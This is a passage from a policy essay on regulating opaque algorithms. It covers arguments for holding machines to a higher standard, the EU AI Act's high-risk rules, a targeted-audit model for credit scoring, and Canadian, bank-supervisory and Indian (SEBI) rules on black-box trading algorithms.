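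Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend holding machines to a higher standard than people. They point to the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. The aircraft's stability software relied heavily on one sensor, and when that sensor malfunctioned, the software pushed the nose down. An everyday explanation would be that the software "believed" the plane was climbing, but investigators needed to know about the design, which a designer could have made safer. People design algorithms and can change them, which they can't do with brains, so Günther and Kasirzadeh hold people more responsible for what algorithms do.

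The crash is a good reason to inspect the design of dangerous systems, but it gives little support to an opacity trigger. The system's dependence on a single sensor is easy to describe and understand, so a rule that covered only inscrutable software could have missed it.

Their other argument concerns models whose "reasons" have no human equivalent. Suppose a network that looks for dogs in photographs relies on the quantity

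*x*₁⁷ · (1/*x*₂³) · *x*₄ · ∛*x*₅,

where each *x* is the colour value of one pixel. Nobody can translate this into a belief such as "dogs have four legs". A post-hoc method could offer an approximate translation, but nobody could check whether it was faithful. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people must fall back on explanations of the design. This is less help than it sounds, because an account of the network's layers would not tell anyone why it missed a particular dog.

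Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that humans are opaque but thinks their opacity is safer than that of AI systems. Human brains evolved slowly and work in similar ways, so people roughly know what mistakes to expect. AI systems change quickly and learn from very different data. They may, for instance, discriminate in new ways that nobody is looking for.

Suppose a dermatologist and a neural network examine the same photograph of a mole, and both advise against a biopsy. The dermatologist says the border is regular and the colour even. The network comes with a heat map that highlights the border. Either explanation could have been made up afterwards, so a patient deciding whether to accept the advice learns about as much from one as from the other. Knowing how often each misses a cancer would be more useful.

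The dermatologist and the network still differ in ways that matter. If the patient mentions that the mole bled last week, the dermatologist may reconsider, but a network that takes only photographs cannot use this information. A second dermatologist offers a partly independent opinion, while a second copy of the network gives the same answer as the first, so every clinic that bought the network shares any blind spot it has. Zerilli and colleagues would answer that wider reach only makes errors more serious, and that a very powerful human official should face the same scrutiny. But investigators can also test the network on thousands of altered photographs, which they cannot do with a dermatologist.

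These differences justify testing machines more rigorously than people. They apply almost as strongly to a readable model, which would also repeat its mistakes in every clinic. Only Hill's worry about unfamiliar mistakes applies much more strongly to inscrutable models.

The double-standard argument is incomplete because it compares machines with people, while an opacity trigger distinguishes between machines. If a readable model judged moles as well as an opaque one, dermatologists' own opacity would be no reason to buy the opaque model. The argument therefore supports opaque models mainly where no readable model performs as well.

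### A spelling aid and a diagnostic tool

Opacity is also a poor indicator of danger. Nearly every large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it, is opaque. A company can build a spelling aid and a tool that suggests diagnoses on the same model, and a rule based on opacity would put both in the stricter category. The same rule would leave out a simple points table used to decide who goes to jail.

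A regulator might have 1,000 registered products built on language models, of which 20 diagnose patients or decide on loans. If its staff can review 50 products a year, reviewing all 1,000 because they are opaque would take 20 years, while reviewing only those 20 because of their use would take about five months.

Supporters of stricter treatment can reply that opacity should count only in high-stakes uses, which is roughly the form of Rudin's proposed mandate. The spelling aid would then avoid the stricter rules, while the diagnostic tool would face extra duties because it is both dangerous and hard to follow. How much the opacity test adds would then depend on whether readable models are available for the same use. Lenders can choose between readable and unreadable models, so a rule can push them towards the readable ones. But if every tool that summarises medical notes relies on a language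 model, the test can't separate one such tool from another.

Any rule based on use is hard to apply to general-purpose assistants, because the same assistant may correct a letter and advise on chest pain. Its developer may not know which task a customer has in mind.

### What the EU AI Act counts as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act is the main example of a law that classifies AI systems by use. Under the Act, a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or is itself such a product, and the product needs a safety assessment by an outside body. A system is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which according to the National Law Review includes employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Opacity plays no part in this classification, but it matters afterwards because Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent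 enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret the output.

The seller's description largely determines what counts as a system's use. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that the seller presents as broadly applicable is high-risk unless the seller consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. A general assistant could therefore be high-risk even if most customers use it only to correct their spelling, so part of the sorting problem returns. But the seller can avoid this by narrowing what it offers, whereas no developer can currently make a large language model transparent.

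These guidelines are a draft, and even the final version will not bind the courts. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports that the consultation was due to run until 23 July 2026 and that the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year.

Article 6(3) also exempts some systems with a listed use from the high-risk category if they pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, keeps the provider's duties to document its assessment that a system is exempt and to register the system.

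Before any of this applies, a system has to count as AI. The Act's definition requires it to infer how to produce its outputs, and the Act's preamble excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) still count some hand-written systems as AI, including expert systems such as early medical programs that draw conclusions about a patient from knowledge that doctors encoded. This distinction between reasoning from encoded knowledge and carrying out fixed instructions will often be hard to apply.

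Logistic regression is a standard way to fit the points in a credit scorecard, but its legal status is unclear. The European Commission mentions it in a passage that excludes systems for improving or speeding up traditional optimisation methods, on the ground that they do not go beyond "basic data processing". The examples that follow concern weather simulations and satellite bandwidth, and none resembles a judgment about a person, so a lender that reads the passage as an exemption for its scorecard may be wrong.

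The table applies the definition to four systems that a lender might use to refuse the same applicant.

| Lender's system | Can a person follow it? | Does it count as AI under the Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Points table that staff wrote by hand | Yes | Probably not |
| Points table fitted by logistic regression | Yes | Unclear |
| Thousands of fixed hand-written rules | Perhaps not | Probably not |
| Boosted trees | No | Yes |

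The definition depends on where a system's rules came from and how the system applies them, not on how opaque the system is. It still overlaps with an opacity test, because rules written by people are usually easier to follow than rules learned by a computer. Excluding human-written rules is hard to defend if the aim is to classify by harm, since a badly written rule can deny loans to thousands of people who would have repaid them.

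In a comment published on Conventus Law, the law firm Linklaters complains that the definition guidelines leave plenty of grey area but doubts that this matters much in practice, because the heavily regulated uses will often need sophisticated technology that is clearly AI. Credit is a likely exception, because simple points tables work nearly as well there as any other method.

The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Union attributed the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Act is therefore an example of how to classify systems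 by use, but it has not yet produced evidence on whether doing so protects people.

### The person the model got wrong

Test results describe a system's performance across a group, and critics say they don't help a person the system has judged wrongly. Suppose a readable model misdiagnoses 5% of 10,000 patients and an opaque one misdiagnoses 3%. The opaque model makes 200 fewer wrong diagnoses, but the 300 patients it misdiagnoses cannot tell from its error rate that their own diagnoses are wrong.

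Defenders of testing can reply that those 200 people are individuals too, and that requiring a readable model would have harmed them. A post-hoc explanation might not have shown the other 300 that something was wrong, either. Babic and colleagues suggest letting people change the inputs or add data and then ask for a new output. Medicine also has checks that don't require understanding the model, such as a biopsy, which shows whether a mole is cancerous no matter who or what misjudged the photograph.

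Testers can also report error rates for narrower groups. Shen notes that each user cares about performance on cases like their own, where it may differ from the average. But data soon become scarce as the groups narrow. If a model makes no mistakes on 50 patients with a rare condition, its true error rate for them could still be almost 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

The reply is weaker outside medicine, where there may be nothing like a biopsy. Applicants who were refused a loan cannot prove that they would have repaid it. The lender has the same problem when it tests its model. It sees repayments only from the people it approved, so its estimate of how many good borrowers it turned away is partly guesswork.

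Some complaints have little to do with accuracy. Babic and colleagues imagine a hospital with too few dialysis machines that allocates them by the predicted extent of each patient's kidney damage. A patient who is denied dialysis may accept the prediction but object to how the hospital ranked patients. For such decisions, Babic and colleagues would use an interpretable model from the start, even if it were somewhat less accurate. Patients would have the same objection if a committee had drawn up the ranking, so their claim to reasons comes from the kind of decision, not the model's opacity. The same is true of a refused borrower's right to reasons under United States credit law.

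## The case for allowing opaque models under targeted checks

A regulator may be able to protect refused borrowers without banning opaque models or fully understanding them. In a targeted audit, the regulator checks a complex model only for one specific harm, such as turning down too many minority applicants. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, worked out mathematically when such an audit does better than a ban on complex models, then compared the two on American credit data. The audit did better, but the ban they tested was unusually harsh.

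### A regulator who sees only a summary

The mathematical model has two players, a lender and a regulator. The lender builds a function that predicts the chance of repayment from an applicant's file, *x*. It wants accurate predictions, so its ideal function, *L*(*x*), is the one with the smallest average squared error. The regulator has a different ideal, *R*(*x*). It may want smaller gaps between racial groups, or it may care more than the lender about what happens in a recession.

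The regulator could demand *R* if it could read the lender's whole function, but the function may have too many parameters to read, or the lender may be protecting a trade secret. The regulator therefore sees only a summary. It picks a few variables, such as past defaults and credit limits, and uses linear regression to find the weights that best reproduce the lender's scores from those variables alone. It then decides what those weights must be. The lender can use any function, however complicated, as long as its summary has the required weights.

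Proposition 1 of the paper gives the lender's best response. Write the chosen variables as *x*ₛ, and split the lender's ideal function into the part that the summary captures and a remainder, *r*, that it misses:

*L*(*x*) = *a* · *x*ₛ + *r*(*x*).

If the regulator requires the weights *b* instead of *a*, the lender will use

*f*(*x*) = *b* · *x*ₛ + *r*(*x*).

The lender adopts the regulator's weights and keeps its own remainder. With squared error, the total loss is the sum of the losses from these two parts, so the lender gains nothing by changing the remainder. The resulting model therefore follows the regulator's preferences on whatever the summary covers and the lender's on everything else.

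### An example with two variables

Blattner and colleagues illustrate this with two facts about a borrower: whether they have defaulted before, and whether they have a home-equity line of credit, which lets them borrow against their house. The credit line is a good sign in normal times and a bad sign in a downturn. The lender judges it by its average effect, while the regulator worries about the downturn.

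The numbers here are invented. Half of the borrowers have a past default, 30% have a credit line, and the two are unrelated. Each score is a predicted chance of repayment.

| Borrower | Share of borrowers | Lender's ideal | Regulator's ideal | Audit of past default | Audit of credit line | Simple model (past default only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No default, no credit line | 35% | 90% | 86% | 80% | 86% | 80% |
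| No default, credit line | 15% | 90% | 66% | 80% | 66% | 80% |
| Past default, no credit line | 35% | 64% | 60% | 54% | 60% | 60% |
| Past default, credit line | 15% | 84% | 60% | 74% | 60% | 60% |

Suppose the regulator audits how the model treats past default and sees average scores of 90% for borrowers without a default and 70% for borrowers with one. Its ideal averages are 80% and 60%, so it requires those figures, and the lender complies by lowering every score by 10 points. Borrowers with a credit line still score 14 points higher than the regulator wants, and the others now score 6 points lower.

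If the regulator audits the credit line instead, it sees average scores of 77% for borrowers without one and 87% for borrowers with one, and it requires averages of 73% and 63%. The lender lowers scores by 4 points in the first group and 24 in the second, and every score then matches the regulator's ideal. The match is perfect only because the lender and the regulator agree about everything except the credit line and the general level of risk.

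The last column shows a ban on complex models, under which the regulator chooses the best formula that uses past default alone. The average squared distance from the regulator's ideal is 42 squared points under the ban, compared with 84 for the audit of past default, zero for the audit of the credit line and 184 for the lender's model with no audit. The ban therefore gets closer to the regulator's ideal than an audit of the wrong variable does. A regulator could easily audit the wrong variable, because past default explains more of the lender's scores than the credit line does, and most explanation software picks the variables that explain the most.

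### When a ban works better

The paper's main theorem generalises this comparison. Let *S* be the variables in the audit and *T* the variables that a simple model may use. The audit is better for the regulator when

min E[(*L* − *R* − *b* · *x*ₛ)²] < min E[(*R* − *b* · *x*ₜ)²],

where E is the average over applicants and each side uses whichever weights *b* make it smallest. The left side is the part of the disagreement between lender and regulator that the audit misses. The right side is the part of the regulator's own ideal that a simple model cannot express. In the example, the right side is 42, and the left side is 84 or zero depending on the variable.

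Banning opaque models is better than auditing them when the regulator and the lender disagree a lot in ways the audit cannot detect, or when a simple model performs almost as well. A large disagreement alone does not justify a ban. Even if the regulator thought the credit line was ten times worse, an audit of the credit line would still correct every score.

The theorem also clarifies the dispute with Rudin, who thinks an interpretable model can usually match a black box on tabular data. If so, the right side is close to zero for loans, and a ban gives up almost nothing. The right side is probably large for chest scans. Much of the disagreement is therefore about a quantity that researchers can measure for each kind of decision.

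The theorem assumes that once a model is simple, the regulator dictates every weight in it. This assumption favors bans, because a real law requiring interpretable models would probably leave the weights to the lender and let the regulator object afterwards.

Blattner and colleagues find that one type of disagreement requires no audit. A hospital might buy a model for deciding which patients to test from a vendor whose own patients are mostly younger. If both want accurate predictions, and the same symptoms mean the same thing in both places, a flexible model can be right for both. A simple model can create a conflict between them. If it uses only blood pressure, the weight on blood pressure also has to account for heart disease, and the right weight depends on how often the two occur together in a particular hospital.

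This result requires plenty of data, and the vendor's data must include the kinds of patients the hospital treats. It would not have helped with the X-ray network that relied on the word "portable", because what the word indicates can vary between hospitals.

### The lending test

Blattner and colleagues then applied the theory to about 300,000 credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They trained boosted trees on 80% of the files, using 518 variables to predict default within two years, and tested them on the rest. They inferred each person's race from their name and address, and classed about 20% as belonging to a minority. The researchers calculated what a lender and a regulator would each choose, without involving real ones.

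The regulator in this test dislikes differences in average scores between majority and minority borrowers. The mathematics shows that such a regulator wants to adjust each score according to how likely it is that a person with that file belongs to the majority:

*R*(*x*) = *L*(*x*) − *k* (*g*(*x*) − *ḡ*),

where *g*(*x*) is that likelihood, *ḡ* is the majority's share of all borrowers, and *k* grows with the regulator's dislike of the gap. Suppose *ḡ* is 80% and *k* is 0.1. A borrower whose file suggests a 90% chance of belonging to the majority loses 1 point, while one whose file suggests 50% gains 3. The lender does not need to know anyone's race to score them this way. The regulator does need data on race, first to calculate *R* and then to choose what to audit, since the best variables for the summary are those that best predict group membership.

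The researchers compared two five-variable summaries. The general summary used the variables that best predict repayment, and the targeted summary used those that best predict minority status. The lender approved anyone with a predicted repayment chance of at least 85%. In the table, a positive gap favours majority applicants.

| Model | Gap in approval rates (points) | Gap in average scores (points) | Average squared error |
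|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, no audit | 4.55 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Boosted trees, general summary | 0.87 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Boosted trees, targeted summary | 0.04 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |
| Five-variable formula, lender's choice | 1.79 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Five-variable formula, regulator's choice | 1.00 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |

The targeted audit nearly eliminated the approval gap and still predicted repayment better than either simple formula. Blattner and colleagues write in their introduction that the simple model reduced the gap by only 1.0 point, but their results table shows a remaining gap of 1.0 or 1.8 points. The simple model therefore did better on fairness than the introduction suggests.

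They describe the audit's loss of predictive power as small, which is a matter of opinion. Giving every borrower the same score would have produced an error of about 0.130, and the unaudited trees reduced that by roughly 0.036. The targeted audit lost about a quarter of this improvement, while the lender's five-variable formula lost nearly half.

The near-zero gap also depends on the 85% cut-off. Average scores still differed by 4 points after the targeted audit, slightly more than under the regulator's simple formula. A lender that charged higher interest to people with lower scores would still charge minority borrowers more on average.

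The two summaries covered quite different things. The general one included the share of a borrower's accounts that had ever been overdue. The targeted one included the average credit card limit, which better reflects past access to credit. In the unaudited model, a higher limit lowered the predicted risk of default, and the weight the regulator required slightly reversed this.

The simple model was a weak benchmark. A linear model that used all 518 variables had an error of 0.0959, close to that of the boosted trees, so most of the simple formula's loss of accuracy came from the limit of five variables. A single commercial credit score had an error of 0.1031, the same as the audited trees. A model with 518 weights is hard to follow, but the additive model built for FICO's data used 23 features, and Blattner and colleagues tested nothing like it. The ranking held when they allowed ten or twenty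 variables. The test shows that a targeted audit can beat a very short formula, but not whether it can beat the best readable model.

In a second test, the regulator cared only about a downturn. The researchers assumed that 50,000 people whose card applications had recently been rejected would all default in bad times and all repay in good times. The targeted audit cut the model's error in the downturn from 0.178 to 0.156, while the regulator's best simple formula had an error of 0.175. The general summary did almost as well as the targeted one, because past trouble with debt predicts both ordinary defaults and defaults in a downturn.

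Blattner and colleagues say that both the lender and the regulator prefer audited complex models to simple ones, but their own figures make this doubtful for the lender in the downturn test. The lender gives the downturn a weight of 20%, so its average error is 0.131 with a complex model under the targeted audit, 0.123 with a simple formula it chooses itself, and 0.142 with a simple formula the regulator chooses. It therefore prefers the audited model only to the regulator's formula.

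### What the regulator has to know

The largest assumption behind targeted checks is that the regulator knows which harm to look for. A regulator worried about race can pick variables that predict race, but nobody would have thought to audit a chest X-ray model for the word "portable". A general summary does not solve this problem. In the lending test, it removed about four-fifths of the approval gap, even though the researchers chose its variables without considering race. But the regulator needed data on race to set the required weights, so it still had to know that race was the concern. In the two-variable example, a general summary would have led the regulator to audit past default and miss the credit line. People who read an interpretable model can find problems they weren't looking for, and regulators lose that benefit if they rely on targeted audits.

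The regulator also needs data and skill, because it has to work out its own ideal model before it can set the required weights. In the test, this meant training boosted trees on the same files the lender used. The theory assumes that the regulator knows as much about borrowers as the lender does. A large banking supervisor might manage this, but a small agency that oversees hundreds of firms probably could not.

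The summary must also be accurate. In the paper it comes from the model's actual scores, but a lender that supplies its own explanation may be able to manipulate it. A lender could also comply in ways the theory leaves out. For example, a lender that cares only about whom it approves might raise some minority applicants' scores from 50% to 60%, which narrows the average gap without approving any of them. Blattner and colleagues expect similar results for yes-or-no decisions, but their proof covers only squared error.

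Regulators could wait and fine lenders whose decisions turn out badly. Blattner and colleagues think this can be useful, but point out that it is slow and that bad results may come from bad luck. Lenders who fear being punished for a recession may refuse too many people.

Finally, an audit needs a legal basis, and United States credit rules no longer include liability for disparate impact, the type of harm examined in the main lending test. Even a successful audit protects applicants only as a group and doesn't give a refused borrower reasons for the decision.

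Because of these limits, targeted audits are most useful where a regulator already knows the main danger and can get the data. They are a poor substitute for readable models where the dangers are unfamiliar and a readable model works about as well as an opaque one.

### Points in Canada's assessment

Several laws and supervisory rules already take opacity into account without making it decide a system's category. Canada's questionnaire for federal departments treats it as one source of risk among many. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) keeps separate questions on secrecy and explainability, and so distinguishes undisclosed logic from inscrutable models, a distinction many laws do not make.

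Another question comes close to a targeted audit because departments must state whether they have checked the system for variables that could be proxies for protected characteristics such as race or sex. The targeted summary in the lending test singled out this kind of variable. Departments must answer the question however readable their algorithm is.

Safeguards can offset everything that opacity adds to a project's risk score. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's current rules, a project that earns at least 80% of the available points for safeguards, such as audit trails and consultation, has its risk score reduced by 15%. A project with 100 risk points would lose 15, which is the most that all the questions about the algorithm can add.

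The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. If departments follow this literally, one that doesn't know whether its supplier's model can be explained gets the same score as one whose model is easy to explain. This is a serious flaw in a form meant to measure opacity.

The level affects what people learn when a department turns them down. At the lowest level, the department only has to publish a general explanation of common results. At the second, it must explain each refusal of a benefit or service to the person affected, including the main factors behind it. Employment and Social Development Canada described its random forest as not difficult to interpret and placed it in the lowest level, apparently just short of the second. If it had called the model difficult to interpret, clients might have had a right to individual reasons,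 which the department said the system could not supply.

Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* gives the same answer for an AI assistant that helps staff resolve old pay cases for government employees. The assistant lists the steps behind each recommendation, and staff can check them against the pay rules. That check is useful, but it doesn't show that the assistant actually reached its recommendation through those steps. The project scored 54 risk points, reduced to 46 for its safeguards, which put it in the second impact level.

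### Risk tiers for bank models

Bank supervisors expect banks to sort their models by risk and to check the riskiest most closely. In the United Kingdom, this sorting is the first of five principles in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), in effect since May 2024. The principles apply to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold.

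Treliant's *Machine learning and AI* describes the original British proposal, under which banks would grade models by criteria that included complexity and interpretability. But the final text lets firms choose their own factors for judging complexity, according to Deloitte's *From principle to practice*. Two banks could therefore put the same boosted-tree model in different tiers.

Canada's bank regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, takes a similar approach in Guideline E-23, effective May 2027. Institutions rate the risk of each model, and complexity is one of several factors.

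On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other American bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Under the new guidance, complexity raises a model's "inherent risk", but how closely a bank should oversee the model depends largely on its materiality. Materiality is determined by the model's purpose and how much business relies on it. A bank that used boosted trees for a $20 million loan portfolio and a readable scorecard for $20 billion of mortgages could class the boosted trees as immaterial and merely monitor their performance, while the scorecard would need rigorous review.

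Under the guidance, measuring interpretability is one way a bank can test whether a model's design is sound. The bank can also examine the theory behind the model or compare it with other models. If a vendor withholds its code, the bank should still try to understand the model's design, data and performance.

The guidance puts little pressure on banks to avoid opaque models. It is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which are among the most opaque systems a bank could use. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which announces the same guidance to national banks, withdraws a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models. It also says a request for information on how banks use AI will follow. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance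 SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

These tiers also serve a different purpose from the audits that Blattner and colleagues propose. The American guidance defines model risk by its adverse financial consequences. A model that wrongly refuses thousands of good borrowers might cost the bank little, so it could rank low.

### The burden of proof after an injury

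Under the European Union's new product liability directive, opacity matters only after a product has hurt someone. The directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. An injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, which may be impossible if nobody can understand how the product works.

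Suppose a patient's insulin pump uses a neural network to set doses, and an overdose badly injures the patient. If the manufacturer hasn't disclosed how the network sets doses, the patient can ask the court to order it to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the pump was defective.

The manufacturer may instead hand over everything, including the network's weights, and experts may still be unable to say why the network chose that dose. The directive's presumption for technically complex cases can then help the patient, who does not have to explain how the network works. The patient might use records of similar overdoses in other patients to show that a defect probably existed or probably caused the injury, and the manufacturer would have to disprove it.

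This rule gives manufacturers a reason to prefer models they understand, because a manufacturer that cannot explain an overdose will struggle to show that the pump was not at fault. Extensive test records would also help its defence, so an opaque pump with strong evidence of safety could still be sensible to sell. The rule works better for injuries than Bathaee's similar proposal would for hidden errors in scores, because a patient who has had an overdose usually knows something went wrong. It does not help someone wrongly refused a loan, because their loss is purely financial.

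## India's trading rule: hidden logic requires a registered analyst

India's rule on trading algorithms deals with purely financial losses and applies before anyone has lost money. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's securities regulator, set it out in a circular issued on 4 February 2025, *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading*. The circular requires providers of "black box" algorithms to register as research analysts, as people who publish recommendations on shares must. The rule clearly covers algorithms whose logic is undisclosed. It is much less clear whether it also covers a published model that nobody can follow, because the main text and the footnotes define the categories differently.

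### Who answers for a trading algorithm

SEBI wrote the circular because retail investors in India increasingly wanted to trade by algorithm, as large institutions already could. Retail investors usually connect through a broker's API, an interface that lets one program send orders to another. SEBI treats the broker as the principal and the algorithm's provider as the broker's agent.

Suppose an investor pays a small software company for a program that places orders through the investor's broker. If the program malfunctions, the investor complains to the broker, which is solely responsible for handling the complaint. The broker must therefore check the company before offering its product. The two may share the subscription fees, but the broker must tell the investor about all charges and prevent conflicts of interest.

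The stock exchange has to approve both the provider and its algorithms. The National Stock Exchange evaluates a provider's background, infrastructure and systems before "empanelling" it, or adding it to its approved list. The broker then needs the exchange's permission for each algorithm and for any later change to it. Every order carries an identifier, so the exchange can trace a flood of strange orders to one algorithm and shut that algorithm off.

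All of this applies however transparent the algorithm is. The circular then divides algorithms into "white boxes", whose logic is disclosed and replicable, and "black boxes", whose logic the user doesn't know and can't replicate. The provider of a black box must register as a research analyst, keep a detailed research report on each algorithm and confirm to the exchange that it has done so. If the logic changes, the provider must register the algorithm again and write a new report.

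Registration also changes who supervises the provider. SEBI does not regulate algorithm providers as such and leaves them to the exchanges and brokers, but it does regulate research analysts. A provider that hides its logic therefore comes under the national regulator, on the theory that a licensed analyst will answer for what customers cannot check. White boxes may also reach the market sooner, because exchanges can register some types of algorithm on a fast track. SEBI gives execution algorithms, its other name for white boxes, as its example.

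The report is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The provider has to keep it and confirm that it exists, but the circular doesn't specify what it must contain or require anyone to show it to customers. SEBI's earlier draft, *Participation of retail investors in algorithmic trading*, called for "a research report", and the final version requires a "detailed" one.

### Replicable or understandable

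The test in the main text is whether the logic is "disclosed and replicable". A footnote to the term "white box" is stricter, since it describes algorithms whose logic and rules are "accessible and understandable to users". The draft had the same categories and footnotes, so the mismatch remained after a public consultation.

The difference matters for a model that people can replicate but not understand. For example, a neural network might read a share's last 20 daily returns, produce a number between 0 and 1, and buy if the number is above 0.5. If the provider publishes every weight, a customer can enter the 20 returns, get 0.53 and place the same order as the provider's program. The customer has then replicated the logic completely but still doesn't know why the answer was 0.53 and not 0.47.

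The table applies both wordings to this network and to three other algorithms.

| Algorithm | Main text | Footnotes |
|---|---|---|
| Secret moving-average rule | Black box | Black box |
| The same rule, published | White box | White box |
| Neural network with published weights | Probably a white box | Not a white box, and perhaps a black box |
| Secret model retrained every night | Black box, possibly a new one each day | Black box, possibly a new one each day |

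An expert could probably work out that the secret moving-average rule compares 50-day and 200-day averages by trying common pairs until one matched the dates of the signals. The provider could therefore argue that the rule isn't a black box, because the main text requires a black box to be both unknown and impossible to replicate. But SEBI presumably meant that users can't replicate the rule from what the provider has told them. The footnote on black boxes makes the provider's argument harder to win, because it also covers any algorithm whose "internal workings and rationale" the user cannot see.

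That phrase creates a different problem for the published network, whose users can see its workings but not its rationale. If an exchange reads the phrase to cover algorithms with either one hidden, the network is a black box. If it reads the phrase to require that both be hidden, the network fits neither class in the footnotes, and its provider would not have to register as an analyst, because that duty applies only to black boxes.

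The main text is easier to enforce. An exchange can ask an independent programmer to rebuild the algorithm from its published logic, then check whether both versions place the same orders. This would expose a provider that publishes a rule such as "buy when our momentum score passes 60" but keeps the formula for the score secret. It would probably also expose a provider that publishes the instructions it sends to another company's language model, because users who send the same instructions may get different answers. It is harder to check whether users understand an algorithm, since a programmer may follow code that most retail investors can't read, and the circular doesn't say which user's understanding counts.

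Publishing a network also helps customers who can't follow how it works, because they can run it on market data themselves instead of trusting the provider's account of its performance. Good results on old prices prove little, since the developer may have tuned the network to those prices, but customers can also test it on prices from after publication. This is a reasonable argument for treating a published network more leniently than a secret rule, even though the rule is far simpler.

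The definition reliably covers undisclosed logic, but it covers inscrutable models mainly when they are also secret. In retail trading, nearly all inscrutable models may be secret, because a provider that publishes its weights lets customers run the model without paying. The wording would work less well in fields where developers routinely publish their weights. If a medical regulator copied the main text, a language model that anyone could download might count as a white box.

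### A model that changes every night

A provider that retrains a secret model every night might have to register it again every trading day. That would mean about 250 registrations and 250 research reports a year for a single product.

Whether this follows depends on what counts as a change in the "logic", which the circular doesn't define. The two averages in the moving-average rule change daily, but the rule stays the same. If the provider replaces the 200-day average with a 180-day one, the rule has clearly changed. Retraining a network might move one of its weights from −0.214 to −0.209 and thousands of others by similar amounts. The provider could argue that its logic is the training procedure, which is the same every night. But a customer might find that the model bought on Monday and, given identical prices, would have sold on Tuesday. SEBI left it to the exchanges to specify when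 a changed algorithm needs new approval.

Publishing the weights each morning might spare the provider the analyst's licence and the reports, but the broker would still need the exchange's approval for any modification to a white box. The rules for both classes therefore favour models that stay fixed between approvals, much as France's limit on self-revising algorithms does. A fixed model gives the exchange something definite to test, but it may trade badly if the market changes while the provider is waiting for permission to update it.

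### Algorithms that investors write for themselves

Investors who write their own algorithms don't need an analyst's licence, however opaque those algorithms are. The draft circular would have made them register every such algorithm with the exchange through their broker. The final circular requires this only above a speed that NSE's standards set at 10 orders per second, according to Finsec Law Advisors' *NSE Releases Implementation Standards for Retail Participation in Algorithmic Trading*. Slower algorithms only need a standard tag on their orders. Investors may run a registered algorithm only for themselves, a spouse, dependent children and dependent parents.

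Someone could therefore train a neural network at home and trade on it without a research report, even if they understood nothing it does. NSE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* explains that these investors also don't have to join the monthly mock trading sessions, because the logic, profits and losses are all their own.

This treatment makes sense if SEBI aims to protect buyers from sellers who know more than they do. The exemption would be odd if SEBI thought inscrutable models were dangerous in themselves, since a network trained at home is no easier to understand. It is therefore some evidence for the narrower reading of the definition, in which the problem is secrecy. The family rule fits that reading less well, because a parent may know as little about a child's algorithm as a paying customer would.

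### Analysts who want to offer black boxes

NSE has told research analysts who asked that they must become algorithm providers before they can sell a black box, so an analyst's licence is not enough on its own. An analyst with a secret stock-picking method therefore needs both SEBI's registration and the exchange's approval, and must declare any cyber or other serious technical incidents from the previous three years.

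The analyst can't avoid this by joining a platform. When asked whether one provider could host several outside analysts' black boxes, NSE said it could not, because providers' algorithms have to run on the broker's own servers. NSE says this lets the broker control risk and keep data confidential.

NSE's answer may have a large effect on the market for black boxes, although the reason for it has nothing to do with opacity. Many analysts know about shares but have never run trading software. If a technology company could sell 20 analysts' strategies through one approved platform, the analysts could share the cost of approval. Under NSE's answer, each must pay it alone, which favours software companies that also obtain an analyst's licence. Customers do benefit in one way, because the same firm signs for a black box and supplies it, so it cannot blame a separate supplier.

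### A start in stages

The rule was due to take effect on 1 August 2025, but brokers and providers asked for more time, and SEBI moved the date to 1 October. Most brokers were still not ready. In a circular of 30 September, SEBI (2025) let those that were ready start on time and gave the rest a series of deadlines.

| Date | What brokers had to do |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2025 | Start under the new rules, if their systems were ready |
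| 31 October 2025 | Apply to register their retail products and at least one strategy |
| 30 November 2025 | Complete the registration of those products and a few strategies |
| 3 January 2026 | Take part in at least one mock trading session |
| 5 January 2026 | Stop taking on new retail clients for algorithmic trading through APIs, if they had missed a deadline |
| 1 April 2026 | Follow the whole framework, without exception |

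The rule has applied to every broker only since April 2026, which is too short a time to learn whether customers of registered analysts lose less money than they would have otherwise.

### Mostly white boxes

NSE's records give some idea of which providers have entered the market. The exchange announces each one in a short notice that names the company and its type of algorithm. For example, *Algo Provider* (2025), dated 25 November, lists Neutrino Trading as "Whitebox". Fourteen of these notices, the latest dated 31 July 2026, cover 14 companies. A summary of another notice, *Algo provider empanelment for providing algorithmic trading to retail investors* (2026), adds Quartgen Solutions, a white-box provider.

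| Type of algorithm | Providers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| White box only | 12 | 80% |
| Black box only | 1 | 7% |
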